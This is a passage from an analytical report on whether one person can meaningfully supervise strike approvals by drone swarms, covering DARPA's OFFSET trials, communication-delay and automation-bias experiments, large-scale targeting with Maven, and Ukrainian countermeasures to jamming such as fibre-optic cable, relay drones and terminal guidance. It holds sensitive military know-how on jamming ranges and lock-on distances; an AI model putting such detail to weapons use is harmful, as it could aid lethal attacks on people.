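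A much larger number comes from DARPA's OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme. In November 2021, a team led by Raytheon BBN took a group of small ground and air robots to a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer yes to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* On most of the main test days, one commander had between 81 and 93 real robots available, as well as simulated ones.

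The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and moved around a model of the town. Before each mission the team prepared a plan, which the commander could start in stages. The commander could also order a task, such as searching a building, and let the software choose which robots to send.

Two people took turns as commander. Sensors recorded their heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and software used the data to estimate their workload every five seconds. The software classed 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates (about 3 per cent) as overload.

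That average includes periods of overload. On the day that important visitors came to watch, the team tried to launch every robot at once, and 16 per cent of the workload estimates in the first 35 minutes were in the overload range. The sensors also could not measure visual workload, because no eye tracker fitted under the headset. Adams and colleagues instead used values from a model of one person supervising one aircraft. This is a serious limitation because the job consists largely of looking at a crowded display.

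Both commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on the project since 2017, so they knew it far better than most soldiers would. Other people helped them by watching for safety problems and changing the batteries.

OFFSET is weaker evidence about strike approvals than the figure of 100 robots suggests, mainly because the commanders gave most of their orders to groups. *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* describes a way to sort robot teams by how the human's work grows with the number of robots. In the easiest class it doesn't grow, since one command moves the whole team. An order to search a building is close to this. Strike approvals are different because each target needs its own decision, so if 100 robots find 100 targets, the human has 100 decisions to make.

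On some shifts, real and simulated robots were available together, and one commander had to select simulated ones individually because launching a real one by mistake could have endangered the safety crew. That commander described feeling "red lined". When the commanders could not rely on the software to choose robots, they had no attention left for anything else. This was probably the work in the exercise most like approving strikes, because each vehicle required a separate choice and a wrong choice could injure someone.

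The targets were also easy to identify. DARPA used AprilTags, printed patterns similar to QR codes, to represent enemies, bombs and civilians. The robots read each tag and looked up what it stood for, so nobody had to decide whether a blurred shape was a launcher or a lorry. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that real image recognition would make more mistakes and could increase the commander's workload.

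The designers also assumed that the commander would be near the fighting and have reliable, fast data links. But the robots at Fort Campbell used an LTE network, the kind mobile phones use, that needed a clear line of sight, so they regularly lost contact. The network itself also failed several times.

The longest overload of the exercise lasted four minutes and 15 seconds and came during one of these failures. The team had temporarily given up on the real robots and restarted with 30 simulated ones, but the commander's orders still weren't going through properly. Although no requests arrive over a broken link, the commander had to work out what had failed and repeat orders, which was harder than supervising the full group.

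On another occasion, the robots' position reports fell at least half a minute behind. The commander kept giving orders knowing the map was wrong, and said afterwards, "We were flying blind." An order to search a building can still work despite an error like that, but a strike approval may go wrong if the supervisor uses the same map to check where friendly troops are.

### Slow links and summaries

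The supervisor can look at other requests while a message is on its way, so adding the link's delay to the waiting time in Cummings and Mitchell's formula would give the wrong answer. If the link adds 40 seconds to every exchange in the first example, each drone's cycle grows from 560 seconds to 600, but the supervisor still works for only 20 of those seconds. One person could then supervise 30 drones instead of 28, because each drone makes requests less often.

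This is hardly an improvement, because each drone spends 90 per cent of its time searching instead of 96 per cent, and every target has another 40 seconds to move. Fan-out is the number of vehicles a person can keep up with, so it can rise while the group destroys fewer targets.

Delay takes up the supervisor's time when a decision needs more than one exchange. A second photograph may arrive a minute after the supervisor asks for it. If the supervisor is studying a different target by then, they have to recall what was doubtful about the first. Cummings and Mitchell call this cognitive reorientation, but could not measure it separately. If reorientation added 20 seconds to each decision, the basic formula would give 14 drones instead of 28.

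Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) tested delay directly in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*. Their 21 participants steered 40 simulated robots around an area containing 40 hidden targets. They found an average of 19.9 targets with no delay and 16.7 with a delay of ten seconds in each direction. With the delay, they also gave about a third fewer commands, presumably because they had to wait 20 seconds to see the effect of each one.

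The delay had one benefit. The robots needed time to settle on a shared direction after each command, so the group held together better when participants waited longer between commands. Walker and colleagues call this benefit of waiting "neglect benevolence."

A simple change to the display recovered most of the loss by showing where each robot would be once a command had taken effect, assuming it kept its speed and direction. Participants then found 18.9 targets, not significantly different from the result without delay. A drone supervisor could use the same kind of prediction for the drones, because the software knows their routes. It would work much less well for the launcher, whose driver can turn off the road, and it can't predict whether someone is about to walk up to the launcher.

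Several of the same researchers varied the amount of data instead. In *Robotic Swarm Connectivity with Human Operation and Bandwidth Limitations*, Nunnally, Walker and colleagues had 25 participants guide 30 simulated robots at three bandwidth levels. At the highest, every robot updated its position on the screen twice a second. At the medium level, the robots shared data among themselves and sent the operator mainly a summary, including the group's average position and spread. At the lowest, only one robot could report at a time.

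Participants did as well with the summary as with the full data. They did worse at the lowest bandwidth, where they also gave fewer commands, probably because they had to wait for enough reports to know what the group was doing.

This is encouraging for the parts of deferral that involve steering. A supervisor doesn't need a continuous position report from every drone, and leaving these reports out frees the link for snapshots. But the evidence for a strike can't be averaged across drones, so twelve drones with twelve possible targets need to send twelve pictures. The OFFSET team had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the images were poor, bandwidth was short and the robots kept losing contact.

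Newer work on large groups under jamming often leaves out the supervisor. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, simulated teams of 200 aircraft with delayed messages, lost packets and areas without radio or satellite navigation. They want people to set goals and authorise actions while the aircraft handle movement. But they describe their jamming as a synthetic test rather than a realistic model of radio, and report no experiment with human operators. The 200 is the number of aircraft their software could coordinate, not an estimate of how many one person could supervise.

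### Twelve requests at once

Jamming makes requests arrive together, a problem that averages don't show. With 12 drones and the same assumed search time of 540 seconds and decision time of 20 seconds, a request comes in about every 47 seconds on a good link, and the supervisor is busy less than half the time.

Suppose a jammer cuts the link for ten minutes, and by the end each of the 12 drones is holding a request. Assume that every request includes a 20-kilobyte snapshot, at the upper end of Scharre's range, and that the link returns at 50 kilobits per second. The drones need about 38 seconds to send all 12 snapshots, which total 1,920 kilobits, and the supervisor then needs four minutes to judge them.

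The supervisor is now the bottleneck. A link ten times as fast would deliver all the pictures within four seconds, but the supervisor would finish only about three seconds sooner. With these figures, the link becomes the bottleneck only below 8 kilobits per second, where a snapshot takes more than 20 seconds to arrive.

Photographs also go out of date while they wait in the queue. If all 12 drones take their photographs when the link returns and approvals expire after a minute, the supervisor can answer only two requests in time, and the other ten drones would have to start again. If the drones instead sent photographs taken in the middle of the outage, even the first one reviewed might be several minutes old.

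A better method is to send a short text list of all 12 requests first, and then have each drone take its photograph just before the supervisor is ready for it. The link can deliver a new picture in about three seconds, while the supervisor is still judging the previous one, so every decision would rest on a fairly recent picture. But the last drone would still wait about four minutes, during which a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel 2.7 kilometres. The drone would have to follow the launcher, which uses fuel and may bring it closer to air defences.

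More supervisors would shorten the queue. A link at 50 kilobits per second could carry enough pictures for six people, who could clear 12 requests in about a minute. They would have to divide the requests without overlap, or two people might judge the same truck from different angles and give different answers. On the last day of OFFSET, two commanders split the town between them. The team measured one commander's workload, which stayed in the normal range throughout. The other commander felt busier than usual, partly from having to explain actions that might conflict with the first commander's.

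The 20-second decision time is the most doubtful assumption, because a supervisor who has just faced a blank screen for ten minutes may be slower or less accurate. Hunt and colleagues tested sudden changes in group size with 34 people recruited online, who watched seven-second clips of simulated drones and had to report the colour of the one that vanished. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy. When the number jumped by eight or more, accuracy fell, and participants described feeling stressed or panicked. Spotting a missing drone is very different from judging a strike, and Hunt and colleagues note that software could do most of that monitoring. But a supervisor who sees 12 requests appear after an outage also faces a large, sudden increase.

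### A backlog in San Francisco

Waymo, whose driverless taxis can request advice from remote staff, has had a real backlog of this kind. According to Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026), about 70 of these staff were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars each. This apparently very high fan-out depends on how rarely the cars need help. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that seven companies, including Waymo, had answered a US senator's questions, but none had disclosed how often their staff step in.

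On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a person a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a spike in these requests that created a backlog and delayed the answers. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that more than 1,500 of the taxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. At least three got in the way of emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

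In Waymo's account, the main problem was not the radio link but too few staff to handle the many cars that sent the same query at once after a single event. The staffing level had been adequate on ordinary days. An enemy could deliberately overload the supervisor of a group of drones in the same way by putting out cheap decoys, each of which would take 20 seconds to review. Thirty decoys would take ten minutes, and the real launcher's request might be anywhere in the queue.

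Waymo responded partly by giving its cars more information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. A military unit could similarly shorten its queue by letting drones attack some kinds of target without a request. The supervisor would then have time to examine the remaining requests properly, but would not review attacks on those kinds of target.

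## Is a quick approval from a small picture a real decision?

A supervisor who spends 20 seconds on each request can keep up with a fairly large group of drones but may learn very little in that time. Before approving a strike on the launcher in the wooded valley, a careful person would want answers to at least four questions.

| Question | What the request supplies | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
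| What is the target? | A label and a small picture | Whether it is a decoy, a wreck or a friendly vehicle |
| Who is near it? | The people and vehicles in view, perhaps with a count from the software | Anyone under the trees, behind the truck or just outside the frame |
| Has the scene changed? | The time of the picture | Everything that has happened since |
| What may the software have got wrong? | A confidence figure | How often the software is right in this terrain, in this weather and against this enemy's decoys |

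Even the target's identity can be hard to judge. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, lists telling a destroyed vehicle from a working one among the things autonomous drones must learn to do reliably. Russian and Ukrainian forces also put out inflatable and plywood copies of weapons. A person looking at a 15-kilobyte still could easily make the same mistakes as the software, because both depend on the same camera.

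The confidence figure is the easiest item to misread. CODE's approval screen showed 90 per cent, and a supervisor might assume that nine out of ten such strikes would hit the right target. That reading is justified only if the developers have compared the software's scores with results in similar conditions. Steckler reports that the best detection models that can run on small onboard computers perform roughly 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions, so a score checked only in the laboratory would be too optimistic. People may also use an accurate figure poorly. Cummings and Mitchell found in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that operators tended to treat all probabilities alike when the display did not show uncertainty visually.

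A snapshot does not show how things are changing. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone on board, partly because the ship's display had the same weakness. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, explains that the crew thought the aircraft was descending towards them when it was climbing away. The display did not show how fast its altitude was changing, so they had to compare readings and do the arithmetic during combat. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, draw a different but compatible lesson from the case. They use it to warn against distrusting machines, because the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew overruled it.

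Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025), in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, object more broadly that digital targeting strips a target of its context, including how it was found. Their essay is about whole targeting systems and reports no experiment, but the point applies to an approval request. The picture of the launcher doesn't show that the drone was searching there because of a week-old report, or that an aid convoy is due on that road at noon. The supervisor may know about the convoy from another source, and such knowledge is one of the best reasons for having a person approve the strike, provided the person will use it to overrule the software.

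### When the software is wrong

Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested almost exactly this question. The US Navy was designing a Tomahawk missile that operators could redirect in flight to a newly discovered target. In the experiment, 64 engineering undergraduates chose a missile for such a target from a printed table, once with the computer's recommendations marked and once without. Half of them also received intelligence that the computer's formula could not take into account and that made its recommendation wrong.

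The recommendations made the students significantly faster but no more accurate overall. When the recommendation was wrong, they made significantly more errors, even though they had the information to reject it. They also did not take significantly longer in those cases, so there is little sign that the conflict made them stop and think. The designers dropped the recommendations and kept only the software that worked out which missiles could reach the target. Choosing a missile is a different task from identifying a launcher, but a drone's supervisor would face the same conflict if the screen showed a recommendation to strike and a report mentioned a convoy.

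In an older experiment that Cummings describes, 39 of 40 people watching simple gauges while doing another task followed incorrect automated directions that they could have checked. In their own experiment with four aircraft, Cummings and Mitchell found signs of automation bias among the three participants whose software fired unless they vetoed it. During the Iraq war, operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system had only ten seconds to veto a launch, and Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people.

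Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, studied how people identify targets. The participants, all civilians, were 135 undergraduates in a laboratory and 423 adults online. Each trial showed eight aerial pictures in about five seconds, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant could change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot had warned that it could be wrong, and its opinions were in fact random.

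When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases in the laboratory and 67.3 per cent online. After a disagreement, their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the laboratory and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent online. The robot's human appearance made little difference. Online, participants still changed their identification in 65.1 per cent of cases when a plain machine showed its answers in a text box, and a software label on a supervisor's screen is also text.

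These participants could rely only on memory, because the symbol was gone. A supervisor can look at the photograph again, so the experiment is most relevant to pictures too blurred to settle the question. Holbrook and colleagues note that their task does not resemble real military procedures. They also found that participants who had first identified civilians were less likely to change their minds than those who had first identified enemies. People were therefore more likely to abandon a strike than to switch to one, which is safer for bystanders.

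Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 members of the public in nine countries to use features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds, and part of the aircraft was obscured. They then received randomly right or wrong advice from what they believed was an AI system or a human analyst.

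People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The figure peaked at 25 per cent among those with moderate knowledge and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to overconfidence among people who know a little about a subject. But changing an answer was not always a mistake, since the advice was sometimes right. Participants had also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 during practice, hardly better than guessing, so many had good reason to accept help.

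The best evidence about soldiers comes from Kahn and colleagues, who ran the same test in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. In trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

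The cadets also changed their answers more often when their adviser had supposedly been tested extensively (8.5 per cent of trials) than when testing was still under way (4.6 per cent). The civilians made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' better results but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were already better at the task during practice, with 77 per cent correct against the civilians' 52 per cent, although adjusting for this did not remove the difference.

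Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would be a serious problem if supervisors did the same with real launchers. The figure is probably misleading, because the study counted advice as followed only if the participant changed their answer. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four-ninths of them, there should be about 524 trials in total. The study counted 516, so it seems to have included trials in which the cadet and the AI already agreed, and a cadet who was already right had no reason to change. The same problem would make the rates for wrong advice look too low compared with those of Holbrook and colleagues, who counted only disagreements.

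None of these experiments tested people whose job is to approve strikes. The cadets come closest, and their results suggest that training can help. But interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Random advice is also an unusual test. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more errors of this kind with automation that is constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. A supervisor who has seen 200 correct labels in a row may therefore be less alert to the next one than a student using an unfamiliar robot.

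### Thousands of targets a day

Recent wars show how quickly software can now supply targets. According to Steckler, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, using the Maven platform, which combines image recognition with other data. Steckler cites an official at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery, as saying that image recognition had raised the number of targets from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, raised the number to 5,000.

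Kahn and colleagues relay a report that Maven got information to senior commanders in minutes, work that used to take hours or days. They also describe an earlier case in which 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

None of these figures shows how long anyone spent on an approval. Thirteen thousand strikes in 38 days is about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. But many people can review targets in parallel, and analysts may have studied a fixed target such as an airfield for years. The figure of 5,000 is a processing rate, and some of those targets may never have reached a commander.

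The time available for each target depends on the number of reviewers. For one person to spend 20 minutes on each of 5,000 targets, a force would need about 140 people on 12-hour shifts. At 20 seconds each, three people could do it. If a team of 20, as in the 18th Airborne Corps, reviewed them all, each target would get just under three minutes. This last figure combines a staff number from one operation with a processing rate from another, so it shows only how much time a small team could give each target, not what happened in Iran.

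Israel's use of Lavender, a system that generated targeting recommendations in Gaza, shows why this caution is necessary. Early press reports described operators who had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues think those reports are probably wrong and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the main decision was how much doubt the rules would allow. An operator could spend half an hour on each name and still have to approve doubtful targets.

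Targeting on this scale also differs from approving a drone's request over a limited link. Maven's users work at headquarters with good connections and can consult other sources, whereas a drone's supervisor may have little more than the request. But the supervisor's picture may be only seconds old, while headquarters staff may be using a database that nobody has updated for years.

### Control and judgement

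Campaigners and governments use rival phrases for what a person must contribute. Article 36, a British group that campaigns for limits on weapons, brought "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013, and wanted it to apply to each attack. In a 2016 briefing paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes wrote that this would require technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent. The user must have accurate information about the intended result, the weapon and the surroundings, and must be able to judge and intervene in time. Someone must also be accountable for the outcome. A person who presses a button because a computer suggests it, without understanding the situation, does not meet this standard.

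The US phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" deliberately avoids the word "control". Firlej and Taeihagh explain that American officials thought "control" was misleading and too restrictive, because it could imply that a weapon needs constant human input. On the American view, people can also exercise judgement earlier, when they design and test a weapon or decide where to use it. A short approval at the end could then be enough if people had already made most of the judgements carefully.

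The US delegation to a United Nations expert group nevertheless gave an example that poses a problem for deferral. It said that an operator may control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise "little, if any, judgment" if the operator is "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" that the weapon recommends. Article 36 would call the same behaviour a lack of meaningful control. The delegation and Article 36 disagree about whether a person must judge each attack, but they agree that approving strikes by reflex does not count as judgement.

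There is a good case that a 20-second approval from one snapshot fails Article 36's standard. The supervisor lacks accurate information about the surroundings if a treeline hides half of them, and cannot tell why the software chose its label. Most of the experiments suggest that people in doubt often defer to the machine. If the strike kills a family, the supervisor can blame the software and its makers can blame the supervisor, so nobody is clearly answerable.

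Distance may make approval easier still. Cummings argues that a computer interface can act as a "moral buffer", which lets people separate themselves from the harm they cause. The argument draws on Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which an authority figure told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. When participants could see that person, 70 per cent refused, but only 35 per cent did when the person was out of sight. A blurred still of a truck makes the people inside seem even more remote than live video does. The experiments are only an analogy, since nobody in them was judging a military target. Cummings's argument also leaves out a benefit of distance, which is that a supervisor who is not under fire can wait without being in danger.

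### How much does a refusal help?

A weak check can still prevent deaths. Suppose again that the software flags an average of 0.9 real launchers and 0.2 lorries, so 82 per cent of its strike requests are right. A supervisor who refuses half of the lorries and, by mistake, one launcher in ten raises that proportion to 89 per cent and halves the number of lorries hit. If the launcher has probably driven away and only 31 per cent of requests are right, the same supervisor raises the proportion to 45 per cent. More than half of the approved strikes would still hit lorries, so the supervisor should stop the search.

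This benefit depends on supervisors telling launchers from lorries, and frequent refusals don't prove that they do. A supervisor who refuses every tenth request without looking leaves the proportion of correct strikes at 82 per cent and lets a tenth of the launchers escape. To find out whether its supervisors make real decisions, an armed force would need to test them with requests whose answers it already knows, including some that the software has labelled wrongly with high confidence.

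The interface can also make it harder to approve a strike by reflex. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the AI's recommendation, or showing it only on request, and they cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced overtrust. But their own participants answered before the robot did and still changed their answers most of the time when it disagreed, so answering first gives little protection when the evidence is too poor to support an answer.

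Asking the supervisor to find something in the picture would probably work better. For example, the supervisor might have to mark the launch tube and count the people in view before the approve button becomes active. If there is no tube to mark, the problem is obvious. This would take time, and an extra 15 seconds per request would cut the basic fan-out estimate in the earlier example from 28 drones to 16. It also would not remove the software's influence, because the drone sends pictures only of things it has flagged. Designers can't delete the recommendation, as Cummings and Guerlain could from their table, because an approval request is itself a recommendation.

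Requiring supervisors to justify their decisions may also help. Cummings describes a flight-simulator study in which people who had to do this made fewer errors from automation bias and performed better overall. Adding more approvers could have the opposite effect, because people tend to feel less responsible when they share a task. Cummings suspects they may treat the computer as another member of the group.

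The remaining safeguard is to ask for another look. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military decisions, criticises earlier experiments for offering only two choices, with nothing in between. Holbrook's participants could only fire or withdraw. In the laboratory, those who gave in to the robot had been about 49 per cent confident in their first answer, compared with 66 per cent for those who held firm. People who are that unsure need better evidence more than they need a second opinion. A photograph from another side could expose a plywood decoy or reveal someone behind the truck, so the operator would not have to rely on the software's label alone to settle the doubt.

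If jamming blocks another picture, the supervisor has to approve or refuse the strike on the evidence already on the screen. The supervisor should refuse if that evidence is inadequate, but can realistically do so only if commanders accept that some refused targets will turn out to have been launchers.

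## How has human control of strikes held up under jamming in Ukraine?

Pilots steer most attack drones in Ukraine until they hit something, so these drones don't send requests for approval to strike. The most common type is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft with an explosive attached. Its pilot watches live video from the drone's camera and flies it into the target. In *Teaching Humans in the Loop*, Matlack and Gill (2026) expected Ukraine to build seven million drones in 2026.

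An FPV drone usually has its own pilot and needs a continuous link until impact. The war has therefore provided much more evidence about how jamming affects a link than about whether one person can supervise a group of drones.

### Where does the link break?

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS in March 2025, draws on dozens of interviews with drone makers and Ukrainian officers. It describes two kinds of Russian jammers. Portable ones protect valuable vehicles and positions by drowning out signals within 200 to 300 metres. Larger ones, with powerful generators, disrupt links over much wider areas.

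The portable jammers cut the link during the drone's final dive, when the pilot has almost no time to react. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone crosses the last 200 to 300 metres in 7 to 11 seconds. Because the jammer is close to the drone, the pilot may still have a clear picture after the drone stops responding.

Terrain can also break the link as the drone descends, without any jamming. Over flat ground, an antenna 4 metres up can reach a drone flying at 100 metres from almost 50 kilometres away. When the drone drops to 4 metres, the limit falls to about 16 kilometres, and hills, trees and buildings shorten it further.

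Wide-area jamming can break the link much earlier. An analyst called Alex from Typhoon, a drone unit in Ukraine's National Guard, told Gosselin-Malo (2025, *Of fiber-optics and FPVs*) about a pilot losing control ten minutes into a flight. Alex said the unit then compares the drone's frequencies, altitude and route with those of earlier flights to work out why.

Some jamming comes from the pilot's own side. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, told CSIS that friendly jamming frequently interferes with Ukrainian drones. One reason, according to Watling (2025) in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, a study for the British defence institute RUSI, is that units attacking on the ground jam heavily to protect themselves from enemy drones. This makes it hard to use their own drones, so they rely more on unguided artillery. A group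 of drones that needed approvals might lose contact with its supervisor just when the assault began. Because the group's messages are short, a commander could in principle pause the jamming for a few seconds to let them through, but such a pause would be little help to a pilot who needs continuous video.

Deferral would also work better against the portable jammers. CSIS reports that recognition software on Ukrainian drones could pick out targets from an average of about 1 kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres in earlier versions. At that distance, a drone could photograph a vehicle from well outside a jammer's 300-metre range and get approval to strike before flying in. However, the supervisor would have to judge a target that takes up very little of the picture, and under wide-area jamming the drone might have to fly a long way back to send the picture.

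### How much of the failure is due to jamming?

Frontline operators told CSIS that missions by small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed only about 10 to 15 per cent of the time, though highly skilled pilots typically manage 30 to 50 per cent. These estimates come from interviews in 2024 and early 2025, not a count of missions, and may be out of date because both sides keep changing their equipment.

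CSIS lists four main causes of failure: jamming, pilots' difficulty in controlling the drones, terrain that blocks the signal, and moving targets. It does not say how many failures each one causes. The signal may also lag by two or three seconds. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone travels 55 to 85 metres in that time, so a pilot who steers towards where a truck appears to be can easily miss it.

Drones with terminal guidance can finish an attack without a link, so their success rate gives a rough upper limit on the share of misses that jamming causes in the final approach. Interviewees from several military organisations and companies told CSIS that such guidance raises the success rate from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. If so, it prevents between 60 and 80 per cent of the misses. Jamming in the final approach probably causes a much smaller share, because the guidance also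 corrects for poor flying, delayed video, hills and moving targets.

Matlack and Gill quote an estimate that up to 80 per cent of a mission's success depends on the pilot's skill, experience and adaptability. Part of that skill is avoiding jamming. Alex's unit studies which frequencies Russian jammers cover and tells its pilots which ones still work, so well-trained pilots may do better partly because they face less jamming.

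Both armies also fire drones that need no pilot, which Watling calls powered bombs. They navigate to a target using terrain, motion sensors or satellite signals, or home in on its radio emissions. Jamming a control link can't stop them, but Ukrainian units generally think they have a low success rate. Air defences intercept them easily, and they often carry too little explosive for the target. Jamming satellite navigation may also send some off course.

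Hit rates can also understate the effect of jamming. Watling found that jamming can effectively close part of the battlefield to radio-controlled FPV drones. If a commander knows this and keeps the drones on the ground, the missions they would have flown aren't counted as misses.

### Keeping the pilot connected

The simplest response to jamming is to change frequency. A drone that stays on fixed frequencies is easy to jam, as the American company Skydio found when its older X2 drones struggled in Ukraine in 2022. After switching, the pilot still has full control and can turn the drone away at any point before impact. But according to Alex, many Russian systems can now cover almost all the frequencies, so it is becoming harder to find one that isn't jammed.

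A relay drone moves the transmitter closer to the target. If a pilot is 15 kilometres from the target and a relay with equally powerful equipment is 3 kilometres from it, the relay's signal arrives 25 times stronger. In open air, a jamming bubble with a radius of 250 metres would shrink to a radius of 50 metres, and a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers those 50 metres in under two seconds. CSIS cautions that relays are not always available or reliable in battle.

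Fibre-optic drones unreel a thin glass fibre as they fly. Commands and video travel through the fibre instead of by radio, so a radio jammer has no signal to drown out. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reported in September that these drones made up 70 per cent of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth.

The Kyiv Independent, by contrast, has described Ukraine as far less reliant on cable than Russia. The National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, so its figure may not be typical. The same Kyiv Independent article reported that the price of a 50-kilometre spool has risen from about $300 to about $2,500, while an ordinary radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350.

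That price rise could change which drone is worth using. If cable drones hit half the time and cost the same as radio drones apart from the spool, each hit would cost about $1,300 at the old price and $5,700 at the new one. Radio drones that hit 10 to 15 per cent of the time would cost roughly $2,300 to $3,500 per hit. This comparison overstates the cost of drones with shorter cables, which need less fibre, and it doesn't apply where jamming stops every radio drone.

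Cable preserves human control better than any other response to jamming, because the pilot can watch the target and call off the attack until the last moment. But Watling notes that FPV pilots have to stay in one place while they fly, and that the enemy can find and strike them even when they use cable. This threat has pushed pilots back from the front and shortened their reach. According to statistics the Ukrainian armed forces compiled during 2025, most FPV kills were within 3 kilometres either side of Ukraine's forward fighting positions.

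Deferral might help here, because a supervisor who only answers requests doesn't need an almost instant connection and could sit much further back. But Ukraine has also found ways to fly larger drones by hand from a great distance. For *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways*, Farrell (2026) visited a regiment whose crews launch the Zozulia, a heavy one-way attack drone that operators can control by satellite internet from anywhere in Ukraine. While the satellite link holds, it has enough capacity that operators don't need to reduce the evidence to a snapshot.

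### Choosing the target before contact breaks

With terminal guidance, the pilot makes the decision to strike earlier because the link will probably fail. CSIS describes how this works on the VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems in Ukraine. The pilot flies the drone towards the target while the screen shows the signal strength relative to the interference. If jamming gets bad on the way, the pilot can turn on a cruise control that holds the drone's altitude, speed and direction until it is through the jammed area.

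The pilot then finds a target, confirms it on the video and locks the system onto it, and the software steers the rest of the way. In a similar system from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, the pilot flips a switch and a red square appears around the target. One algorithm follows the target in the picture while another flies the drone. The part costs about $50 to $100.

A drone on cruise control keeps flying after it loses contact with its pilot, but it hasn't been given a target, so it doesn't attack anything. Only lock-on commits it to a strike. A drone with both can cross a jammed area and still leave the choice of target to a person, provided the link works again on the far side.

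Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* reports that such systems guide a drone over the last 100 to 1,000 metres. At 100 kilometres an hour, the person therefore makes the final choice about 4 to 36 seconds before impact. This compares well with the one-minute approvals in the earlier example, and the person has just been watching live video rather than relying on a still. But 36 seconds is long enough for somebody to walk 50 metres to the vehicle. Another Ukrainian system, ZIR, can operate autonomously from up to 3 kilometres away, a distance that would take nearly two minutes to cover at the same speed.

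Whether the pilot can still stop the attack depends on the link. A VGI-9 pilot who still has contact can make small corrections, for example to hit a tank where its armour is thinnest, but in a jammed area the pilot can do nothing. Lipa, the pilot whose Bumblebee drone attacked a building in Borysivka, gave up that control by flipping the switch.

| Response | Does a person choose the target? | Last human decision | Can a person still stop the strike? |
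|---|---|---|---|
| New frequency | Yes, by steering | Just before impact | Yes, while the frequency works |
| Relay drone | Yes, by steering | Just before impact | Yes, while every part of the link works |
| Fibre-optic cable | Yes, by steering | Just before impact | Yes, unless the cable breaks |
| Terminal guidance | Yes, by locking on | About 4 to 36 seconds before impact at 100 km/h, if lock-on is at 100 to 1,000 metres | Not once jamming cuts the link |

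### Does terminal guidance work?

Interviewees told CSIS that terminal guidance lets one or two drones do what used to take eight or nine, which suggests a huge improvement. A few months later, Watling heard nearly the opposite from an experienced weapons officer in a Ukrainian drone regiment, who said that pilots "would never use pixel lock if they can maintain the video feed". Pixel lock is terminal guidance that follows a patch of the picture. The officer said it causes "a massive reduction in effectiveness" except against certain targets.

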